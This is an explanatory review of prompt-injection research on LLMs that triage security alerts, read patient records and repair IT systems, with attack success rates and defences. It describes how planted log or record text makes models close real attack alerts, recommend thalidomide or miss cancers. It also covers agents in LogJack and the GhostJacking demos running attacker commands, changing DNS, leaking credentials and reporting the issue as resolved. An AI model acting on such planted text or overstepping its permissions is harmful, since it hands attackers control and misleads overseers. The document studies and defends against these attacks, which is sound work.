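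In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks that split the injected text across several entries, which defeats filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%. Hiding activity was only one of the attackers' goals, which also included raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output, so 83.4% is not the share of intrusions that went unnoticed.

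### Triage without an attacker's text

Canale counted how many attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue, which is closer to what a security operations center needs to know. Its simulated company had 200 people and 35 kinds of log, and produced about 415,000 events a day. Detection software combined weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts. The language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some facts from company records, such as whether an engineer was on call. If the model answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

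In a two-day run, the detection software found 39 attacks and raised 32.7 false positives a day. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, cut the false positives to 2.7 a day, and the larger Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3, a reduction of about 90% in each case. But flash-lite left 17 of the 39 attacks with no open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12.

Canale found no sign that the models had invented evidence. Every event they cited was in the material they had received, but they misinterpreted it. Asking a model to check its own work may not help. In the alert-triage study by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but changed 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Another design, in which the agent checked its work by generating questions, corrected 25 errors but introduced 132.

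Canale then added fixed, instruction-like text to fields an intruder can write to and compared each attack with and without it. In the first test, the text reached flash-lite in 13 attacks and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed any of them because of it. In a second test, the text filled every field the intruder could write to. Flash-lite closed one attack because of it but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated some attacks as more serious. Writing commands to the model may therefore give it further evidence of an attack.

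### Explanations instead of commands

An adaptive attacker did much better. Canale had a language model write text for the same kinds of field and try again after seeing only the triage verdict. Some runs also applied a deterministic policy, a fixed rule in ordinary software that lets the triage model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score is below 0.9. The percentages in the table cover only attacks that the triage model did not close when there was no injected text.

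| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks examined | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |
| Within four attempts, with the policy | 22% | 8% |
| Within eight attempts, with the policy | 30% | not tested |

If each attempt on flash-lite had an independent 22% chance of success, eight attempts would close about 86% of the attacks, but they closed 56%. For Gemini 4, three further attempts closed no more attacks. Evidently, some attacks were easy to explain away, while others were still not closed after repeated attempts.

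Repeated attempts are also risky for an intruder, because the model called the activity malicious in 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4. A real intruder would rarely see the triage verdict, but might guess it from whether a stolen account kept working.

The successful texts gave innocent explanations for the activity and contained no commands to the model. One renamed a program to look like a debugging session approved for an urgent repair. Another disguised a command as a routine health check, and others cited a maintenance ticket in a request for emergency access.

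Canale's prompt instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. A model can follow this rule exactly and still be misled, because a justification field is meant to explain the request. The prompt also included the correct guidance that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with emergency access during incidents as an example. A triage model needs this information to dismiss false alarms, but it may also have made the attacker's explanations more convincing.

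A model that follows an injected instruction takes on a different task, while one that accepts a false statement continues its original task with wrong information. If engineers found an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, it would prevent the first failure but not the second, because it would not check whether the text is true.

False authority and forged structure both combine a command with a false claim. In a forged note, a supposed administrator asks for a harmless label and claims that someone has approved the entry. A forged verdict makes the analysis look already complete. These false claims may be why both techniques worked on GPT-4o-mini when plain commands mostly failed. But plain commands worked in LevelBlue's demonstration, and Dai and Guerra-Manzanares found that explicit injections were, on average, the most effective kind against triage.

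A SOC can check a factual claim against records the intruder cannot edit. For example, a ticket system can show whether a cited ticket exists and who opened it. The company records that Canale gave the models covered roles, working hours and on-call status, but not tickets. Even these records helped. With them, 30% of all attacks still reached analysts after flash-lite's triage, compared with 21% without them.

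Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. Software could then reject a verdict that relies only on fields the visitor wrote. Neither check would stop an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account and used it to open a real ticket.

### A policy that decides before the model

Canale's complete pipeline limits its reliance on the model's judgement. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container (the isolated environment it runs in), go straight to analysts. The detection software links related people, devices and services, so that evidence about one raises the risk scores of the others. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also bypasses the model and goes to analysts. The model reads the remaining alerts and can close one only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. A misleading explanation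 written into the logs therefore has no effect on the alerts that bypass the model.

Over three two-day test runs, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model did, and whether the other 25 did depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and all 25 attacks still reached analysts. It closed 109 alerts that showed events from real attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On three new runs, generated after Canale had fixed the design, Gemini 4 closed every alert for four attacks, so analysts did not see them.

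Canale also tried the adaptive attacker on the full pipeline. Only eight of the 25 attacks included text the attacker could write, and Gemini 4 closed one of those on a repeat run before any text was added. The attacker failed to erase any of the other seven. In two of them it got the targeted alert closed, but each attack had other alerts that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to show that the pipeline is safe, because a true success rate of 35% would still produce no successes in seven attempts about 5% of the time.

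Better detection software helped more than the limits on the model. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks in the queue with simpler detection software and 67% with the linked version, with the same number of false positives. Across the three test runs, the limits on closing alerts kept four more attacks in the queue but added 2.5 false positives a day.

The confidence threshold also depends on the model's confidence figures being meaningful. Canale trained a small local model to replace Gemini, and its confidence figure was 0.9 for every answer, so the threshold never stopped it. The version trained for one pass through the data erased 15 of the 25 attacks, while a version trained for two passes erased none but left more false positives.

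Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, cut the number of erased attacks in the pipeline from 15 to four. But in separate triage tests on attack types missing from the training data, the models from all six reinforcement learning runs closed 43% to 86% of attack alerts, compared with 36% for the model they started from.

The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 points if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, which is a high threshold for dismissing an alert. Canale tried a penalty five times as large, with mixed results, so this explanation remains unproven.

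The pipeline's success also depends partly on the simulation, which had complete logs and far more attacks than a real company of 200 people would face. Each attack tended to raise several alerts, so it could still be caught if the model wrongly closed one. A real security operations center would probably merge those alerts into a single incident to save analysts' time. If a model then judged the incident as a whole, one wrong verdict could close all of the attack's alerts.

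The policy also covers only attacks that the detection software finds. In the three test runs, the software found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks.

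## Text in patient records that misleads a clinical model

Like security logs, health records contain text from outsiders that can't be left out, because clinicians need to know what the patient, the referring doctor and the previous hospital reported. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) names retrieved documents, notes in the record and the patient's own account as three sources of such text. It warns that clinical AI systems increasingly act on context they cannot verify.

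### Who can write what the model reads

| Text | Usual author | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient message | The patient | A portal login, their own or a stolen one |
| Referral letter or outside record | Another practice or hospital | Access to the sender's system, or a forgery the hospital accepts |
| Copied note | Hospital staff | Text in a letter or message that staff later copy |
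| Retrieved guideline | A medical society, publisher or website | A page on the open web, or a false document in the hospital's library |
| Words hidden in an image | Whoever made or handled the image | A chance to alter the file before the model reads it |

Patients can add misleading text most easily, because the patient portal is meant for them to write in. They can usually mislead a model only about their own care, but some may want to do so, for example to get an opioid.

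Outsiders cannot write in progress notes directly, but a clinician may paste in a sentence from an outside letter. Without its source, that sentence can look like the hospital's own finding. Mistakes can spread the same way. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) found that unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes pass into later summaries.

Images often come from outside the hospital too. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that external radiologists send scans to hospitals on unprotected discs or through servers with varying protection.

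All the experiments below start with the false text already in place. They measure what a model does after reading it but don't measure how often an attacker could get it into a real hospital's records.

### Messages altered on the way to the model

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, 108 with an attack and 108 without one as controls. In both conditions, they ran 12 clinical scenarios three times on each of three small models.

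Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. In the attacked conversations, software added hidden text to this request. The attack succeeded if the model then recommended something unsafe or contraindicated. In the last two turns, the patient asked about safety and the model gave follow-up advice.

In the milder scenarios, the hidden text used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, sound reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented guidelines or meta-analyses to support treatments such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

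The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models gave the recommendations the attacks were meant to produce in 3.7% of the controls. The attacks succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, but the other two models recommended it in all six attempts against them.

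The overall success rate combines attacks that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Five of the 12 scenarios promoted only red ginseng, and all 45 of those attacks succeeded. Of the other 63 attacks, 57 (90%) succeeded. The paper reports 33 successes in 36 attacks for the most dangerous group, but its list of scenarios implies 45 attacks, so the correct count is probably 42 of 45. Either count gives a success rate above 90%.

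The bad advice was still there at the last turn in 69.4% of attacked conversations, even though the patient had asked about safety. In the opioid scenarios the figure was 50%, but 27.8% of the control conversations also contained inappropriate opioid advice by then, so the attack accounts for less than half of those failures.

In October 2025 the team ran a smaller test on three leading models of the time, using only the thalidomide scenario and five attacks per model. This time the software put the hidden instructions before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four, while none did so in the controls. The test showed that larger models could fail too, but five runs per model on one scenario are too few to establish how often. Newer models have since replaced all six that the team tested.

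Both tests also assume that the attacker can change a message between the patient's keyboard and the model. Lee and colleagues suggest that malicious code in the browser, such as a compromised extension, could do this. That is a strong assumption, and code with that much access could probably also rewrite the chatbot's answer on the patient's screen, so the attacker would not need to deceive the model. The hidden text also reached the model as part of the user's request. A model may treat the same words differently when they appear in a referral letter or a guideline, so 94.4% is not an estimate of the risk from text in a health record.

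### Following an instruction and causing harm

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares malicious instructions injected into the user's question with those injected into a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 medical test cases are attacks, with 644 in the question and 582 in a document. The other cases are harmless or borderline questions, some of which test whether a model refuses legitimate requests.

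The team tested 13 models with public weights. Another language model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The benchmark counts a grade of 2 or more as a successful attack and a grade of 3 or more as severe harm. The table shows both rates for four of the models, without added defences.

| Model | In the question: grade 2 or more | In the question: grade 3 or more | In a document: grade 2 or more | In a document: grade 3 or more |
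|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

When the attacker's instruction was in the question, most of the successful attacks caused severe harm. When it was in a document, attacks on Qwen 2.5 32B still succeeded more than half the time but almost never caused severe harm. Lee, Jang and Choi explain that many of the milder failures involved framing, citations or formatting and did not include dangerous treatment advice.

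A test should measure obedience and harm separately, because a model that obeys an instruction to cite a fake guideline may still recommend the right dose. A test that counts only obedience would score that answer the same as one recommending a fatal overdose. A defence can also improve one measure while worsening the other. For MMed-Llama, a stricter system prompt cut the rate of successful document attacks from 92.2% to 82.8%, but the rate of severe harm rose from 64.1% to 71.9%.

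MPIB only partly separates harm from obedience to injected text. Both of its rates are cut-offs on the same harm scale, so neither measures whether the model followed the injected instructions. A full comparison would need a separate label for obedience.

The exact percentages are also uncertain. The number of graded answers implies 131 attacks per model, so one case moves a rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The grading model's output was unusable for 27% of the attacked answers, and the benchmark counts them all as harmful. This may inflate the higher rates, but it cannot explain a rate as low as 1.6%.

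### Instructions hidden in images and letters

Clusmann and colleagues tested injected instructions on vision-language models, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They used three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. The injected text told the model to describe the organ as healthy. It appeared in the written prompt, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it. Some versions were faint or tiny to make them hard for a person to notice.

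Across 594 attacks, all four models missed many more cancers.

| Model | Cancers missed without injected text | Cancers missed with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models were unreliable even without an attack, and newer ones have replaced them. Making the text faint to hide it left it about as harmful for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus, however, missed 69% of cancers when the text was obvious and 14% when it was faint, and it may have been unable to read the faint words.

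The team also tried adding a prompt about ethical behaviour, and using a second copy of the model to check for malicious content and correct the first answer. Only the ethical prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly helped, cutting successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy received the same image as the first, so the injected text could mislead it too.

Every image in that study showed cancer, so the attacks could only hide disease. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested both hiding and inventing bleeding in surgical video. When clips without bleeding carried text saying there was bleeding, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3%. When the text said no bleeding was visible, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100% to 77%.

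Across all the surgical tasks, text that stayed on screen throughout the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50%, while text at the start lowered it only to 71%. Text disguised as device information had little effect on Gemini's detection of bleeding but lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 80% to 50%. Like the browser attack, these attacks would require access to the connection between the camera and the model.

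Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, put hidden instructions into hospital discharge letters as well as images. Some instructions told the model to leave out disease, and others to favour a particular drug. The most effective version imitated the control markers that software uses to divide up a model's input. With this version, nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, appeared in all 50 answers about the letters, which read like ordinary medical advice. No answer about an unaltered letter recommended the drug.

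Two physicians assessed a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of the ones that left out disease. A clinician who also read the letter could notice the omission, but a summary saves time only if the clinician does not have to reread everything.

Hauke and colleagues also used software that translates a model's internal activity into words, and had another model check those words for signs of manipulation. When the letters contained a fake style guide with instructions to leave out disease, this method detected the attack on Gemma 3 27B in 49 of 50 cases, while checking the answers alone detected it in two of 50. But it detected only seven of the 50 nifedipine attacks that used imitation control markers. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a vendor's model usually does not have.

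### False statements without instructions

As with security logs, a false statement in a health record can mislead a model without giving it an instruction. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published a study of this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They took real discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The researchers also tested models on health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians.

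The models accepted false information about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate was almost 47% for discharge summaries and 9% for Reddit posts. Medical Brief reports that GPT-4o accepted about 10% of the false claims, while the weakest models accepted more than 60%. It also reports that models tuned for medicine did worse than general ones.

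The researchers concluded that the style of a claim affects these models more than whether it is true. But the comparison between hospital notes and Reddit does not isolate style, because the claims were different too. A model may recognise common myths because its training data often includes public debunkings of them, which would not exist for a newly invented recommendation. Putting the same claims in both settings would be a fairer test.

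The study team presented each prompt once in neutral form and ten times with a named logical fallacy, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, but Reuters reports that an endorsement from a supposed senior clinician made them more likely to accept it. HealthExec reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's own release reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

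A warning in the prompt helps somewhat. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes an experiment in which researchers put one invented disease, symptom or test into each fictional case. Chatbots often explained the invented term in confident detail, and a one-line reminder that the information might be wrong cut these errors nearly in half. A later study tested safety reminders against unsafe clinical instructions and found that they reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The remaining harmful choices would be more dangerous if the model could place orders itself.

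### Why several agents can make the same mistake

In some experimental systems, several agents discuss a case before giving a joint answer. If one agent makes a mistake, the others may catch it. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested whether this discussion also protects against false text in the record.

The researchers compared a single model with two multi-agent designs. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and assigns it to one clinician agent or a team. MedAgents recruits specialist agents, which revise a shared report until they agree. The researchers tested all three setups on Qwen3.8-27B and also tested the single model and MDAgents on Llama-3.3-70B. They ran a smaller test of both multi-agent designs on MedGemma-27B, a model with extra medical training.

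The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random and, at the end of the patient's case, added a passage supporting it. Of the eight kinds of passage they used, two contained instructions to the model and six contained persuasive material, such as an invented study, a supposed specialist's opinion or a note reporting expert consensus.

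An attack counted as successful only if the system answered correctly without the passage and gave the attacker's chosen answer with it. The success rate therefore excludes mistakes the system would have made anyway.

With Qwen, the attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against the single model and less often against the multi-agent systems, at 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents. With Llama, the attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

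A group of agents offers less protection than it seems to when the same text misleads all of them. Suppose three agents each have a 30% chance of being wrong and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of cases. If the same passages always mislead all three, the majority is wrong in 30% of cases, as often as a single agent.

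The agents in these systems all read the same record, so their errors are not independent. Without an attack, most agents in MDAgents teams running on Llama agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. With the injected passage, they did so in almost two thirds of cases, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. A group might do better if some agents never saw the suspect text.

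### Checking clinical judgements against the patient's findings

Existing defences mostly look for text that gives instructions. PromptArmor, the strongest overall, uses a language model to find injected text and then removes it. It stopped nearly all the plain instructions but few of the notes claiming expert consensus, which contain no instructions and look like something a clinician might write. Even against the existing defence that worked best on them, these notes succeeded in 31% of cases with MDAgents on Qwen and 44% on Llama.

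Models that followed these notes when making a decision from the record could often reject them in a separate check. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a system had followed the injected text and asked the same model to compare that text with the patient's findings. The model rejected the text 84% to 89% of the time.

Their defence makes this check a separate step. Doctors' notes commonly distinguish what the patient reported and what the examination and tests found from the assessment and plan. The defence likewise divides the record into observations, such as blood test results, and interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations.

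One of the paper's examples, adapted from a MedQA question, concerns a newborn exposed to HIV. Without an attack, MDAgents recommends zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. The attacker adds a note saying that expert consensus favours reassurance and follow-up, and MDAgents switches to that advice. A real baby treated this way would miss the preventive drug. The defence then works in four steps:

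1. A small model labels each sentence. In the part of the record shown, it finds one observation and two interpretations. One interpretation says that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk, and the other is the attacker's note.
2. A second model asks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. The attacker's note supports reassurance, so the check continues. If no interpretation had supported the answer, the answer would have stood.
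3. A third model compares each interpretation with the observations and with its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore who supposedly made each claim. The statement about high risk passes, and the attacker's note fails.
4. Software removes the failed note and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. MDAgents decides again and recommends zidovudine.

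Without the first step, the attacker's note could serve as evidence for itself. When Sakib and colleagues left that step out in a test on 100 questions, the consensus note succeeded 33% to 40% of the time, compared with 10% under the full defence.

The table shows how often attacks on MDAgents succeeded on the full set of MedQA questions. The plain instruction told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give the attacker's answer.

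| Model and injected text | No defence | PromptArmor | Check against findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain instruction | 57.6% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, expert consensus | 38.3% | 32.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen, all eight kinds | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama, plain instruction | 99.8% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama, expert consensus | 53.4% | 43.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama, all eight kinds | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

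Across all the Qwen and Llama systems, the new defence lowered the average attack success rate on MedQA to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. In the smaller, 100-question test on MedGemma, it cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 6.0% for MDAgents and from 44.9% to 4.9% for MedAgents. PromptArmor still did better against plain instructions, so the two methods might work well together, though the paper does not report testing them in combination.

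The defence also worked on questions from MedMisBench, a benchmark that *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) introduced with 10,932 medical questions and 48,889 pieces of misleading context. It lowered the attack success rate to about 5% for MDAgents and below 4% for MedAgents. It was less effective on MPIB's poisoned documents, where harmful answers from MDAgents on Qwen fell from 154 to 82 out of 582. Some of the MPIB questions may contain fewer patient findings to check a claim against.

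An adaptive attacker also did much better than a fixed one. Sakib and colleagues had a language model rewrite the injected text up to five times, seeing the final answer after each attempt. They did not tell the attacking model about the defence. On 100 MedQA questions, the attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it.

The check can also reject good advice. Adding a consensus note that supported the correct answer raised the MedQA accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen from 89% to 98%. With the defence on, accuracy was 93% because the checker rejected some of these notes. The loss was largest on the hardest set of questions, where the notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but accuracy was only 52% with the defence on.

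These losses are built into the method because the checker accepts only claims it can confirm from the findings and its own medical knowledge. It is therefore most likely to discard a specialist's opinion when the model does not know the answer, which is when that opinion is most valuable. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which would help only if attackers could not write to those sources.

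The tests used exam questions and benchmark cases, which are much shorter than a real patient's record. The check costs about $2 per 1,000 cases, but a long record would cost more to check because the first step examines every sentence.

The defence also assumes the observations are true. If an attacker changes a laboratory value, the checker will judge the clinicians' conclusions against the false result and may remove the correct ones. A hospital would have to compare the record with the laboratory's own data to catch the change.

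## Deceived models that can issue commands and clinical orders

Injected text can cause a triage model to give a wrong verdict, which an analyst may still correct. An agent can also respond with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as "disable user" and an account name. Ordinary software checks that the agent has permission to use the tool and then runs it, but does not check why the agent made the call. An outsider who can steer the agent can therefore use its permissions without stealing a password. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

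*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a SIEM-connected agent that can block network addresses, stop programs, delete files and disable user accounts. In one of the attacks the paper covers, the agent uses these tools on a healthy machine, so the company's own security software causes the outage. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated EHR, where they can order drugs, refer patients, book appointments and send messages to patients.

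### From an error message to a command

An attacker may not need an account to reach such an agent, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025). They studied agents that look after IT systems. These agents read logs and performance data, work out why something has failed, and either recommend a repair or carry it out. The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker looks at the public parts of a website to learn what software it runs, then chooses a change that would weaken it, such as going back to a version with a known security flaw.
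2. The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, for example for pages that don't exist. Text in the requests gives a false explanation for the failures and presents the harmful change as the remedy.
3. The application logs the failed requests along with this text, because engineers normally need such details to find faults.
4. The failures set off an alert. In the main experiments, this took more than 100 errors within a minute.
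5. The alert starts the agent, which searches the logs and finds an explanation that fits the errors. It fits because the attacker caused the errors.
6. The agent recommends the supposed remedy to an engineer or, if it has permission, issues the commands itself.

In one run, the agent looked at performance data first and reached the planted text at its fifth step. It then recommended installing software from the attacker's source. It supported this recommendation by citing the exact version of the web server, which the attacker's text had not mentioned. A true detail like this could make the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who has to approve the repair.

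Pasquini and colleagues tested each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies five times. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's remedy in about 90% of the 180 runs. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. Among the applications, the rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking site that recorded only the web addresses of requests, because encoding those addresses garbled the planted text.

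The team tried ten ordinary injected commands, three times each, in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In more than half of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. This matches Canale's results with triage models, which were easier to mislead with innocent explanations than with commands.

The team's defence, AIOpsShield, stopped every attack in their tests. It sends harmless marker text through an application and records which log fields the marker reaches. From then on, it replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels before the agent reads them. It could miss fields the marker never reached. The method suits fault-finding because what visitors type rarely helps explain a fault, but it would suit a SOC less well because those fields also hold the evidence of an intrusion.

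### Which models run planted commands

Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model recommended a command, while Shah's LogJack benchmark measured whether agents would issue the commands themselves. The benchmark contains 32 attack texts in cloud logs, error reports and similar records, and 10 harmless records for comparison. In April 2026, Shah ran each one five times on each of eight models, for 160 attack runs per model. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged.

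In the main condition, the prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The table also shows how often the models ran the planted command when the prompt added an instruction to report their findings and not fix anything.

| Model | Ran planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the attack | Ran planted command when told not to fix | Ran dangerous command on harmless records |
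|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

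Six of the eight models also ran commands that would have let an attacker run code on the machine. The two Claude models never did, even when the prompt told them to carry out fixes directly.

The most effective texts looked like routine repair notes. An obvious attack failed against GPT-4o in all five runs, but a command that cited an invented company procedure worked in all five of its runs. Devstral's stated reason for one command was that the logs documented the solution. An engineer might trust a colleague's note for the same reason, but anyone who can cause an error can write in these logs.

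Telling the agent not to carry out fixes worked well for every model except Llama. It also stopped the dangerous commands on harmless records, even for Llama. But this instruction rules out automatic repair and works only if the model follows it. An agent that can only read logs cannot run a planted command, even if it has been deceived.

Recognising an attack did not reliably prevent harm. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a text as suspicious and removed the web address it would have sent data to, but then ran the rest of the command and tried to change a production setting. Shah also notes that Sonnet 4.6 flagged the attack in 115 runs and issued dangerous commands in 31. These totals are weaker evidence than they seem because they add up to 146, fewer than the 160 runs, so the model may never have done both in the same run.

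Some models issued dangerous commands even without an attacker. Some of the harmless records described repairs that engineers had already completed, to test whether a model would repeat the commands. Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of these runs and Opus 4.6 in 18%. Sonnet 4.6 issued none, so the planted text probably prompted its dangerous commands in the attack runs, although Sonnet never copied a planted command exactly.

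Shah's results may overstate the danger for many companies because the agents tested could run any command, while deployed agents often have narrower tools. But Shah did not test an adaptive attacker, so the results could also understate the danger.

### Why guardrails missed the attacks

Shah also passed the records through commercial guardrails. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged only the most obvious of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the logs. A free classifier from ProtectAI caught one attack and wrongly flagged a harmless record.

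The guardrails detected the same attack texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Shah's explanation is that such filters learn to recognise typical injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like normal technical text, and logs often contain real repair commands. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it does not show which matters most. When Shah reported the problem, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover guardrail bypasses.

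Koutidis and colleagues got much better results with a guardrail that uses a language model to screen each input. It caught 94.5% of 200 attack texts in log formatting and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the attack texts came from published collections of harmful requests, which look out of place in a log, while a plausible repair instruction does not. The guardrail also raised the median response time from 0.3 seconds to 14 seconds, so the team advises against using it where a response must be immediate.

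### GhostJacking: attacks on commercial products

At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet Security demonstrated attacks of this kind on widely used products and named the technique GhostJacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes attacks through Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, and through Datadog and Sentry, which collect logs and error reports.

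In the Cloudflare attack, a malicious request contains text disguised as a security scanner's finding. The firewall correctly blocks the request and logs it, including the text. When a user later asks a coding agent to review the blocked requests, the agent accepts the false finding and "repairs" the problem by changing the company's DNS records, which tell other computers where to send its web traffic and email. The changes can redirect both to the attacker. In the demonstration, the agent had permission to read the firewall's logs and change DNS settings, and the attack needed both permissions. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent also reported the issue as resolved.

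Tenet says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media reports that the agent was running Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command word for word in LogJack. The two measures differ, since Tenet counted takeovers and Shah counted exact copies of a command. Shah also wrote a fixed set of texts by hand, whereas Tenet had an AI agent devise one of its attacks by trying out wordings on another agent. Each refusal gave the attacking agent information about what the target would accept. A low score against fixed texts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

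The Datadog attack used access keys that companies had left visible in their websites' code. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. An outsider with such a key can add a fake alert to the company's logs. In the demonstration, Claude Code then ran the attacker's command and leaked cloud credentials.

In the Sentry attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a fake error report and repeated the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent then acted on Seer's analysis and ran the attacker's software. By then, the remedy no longer appeared to come from an outsider, so a warning about untrusted error reports might not have helped.

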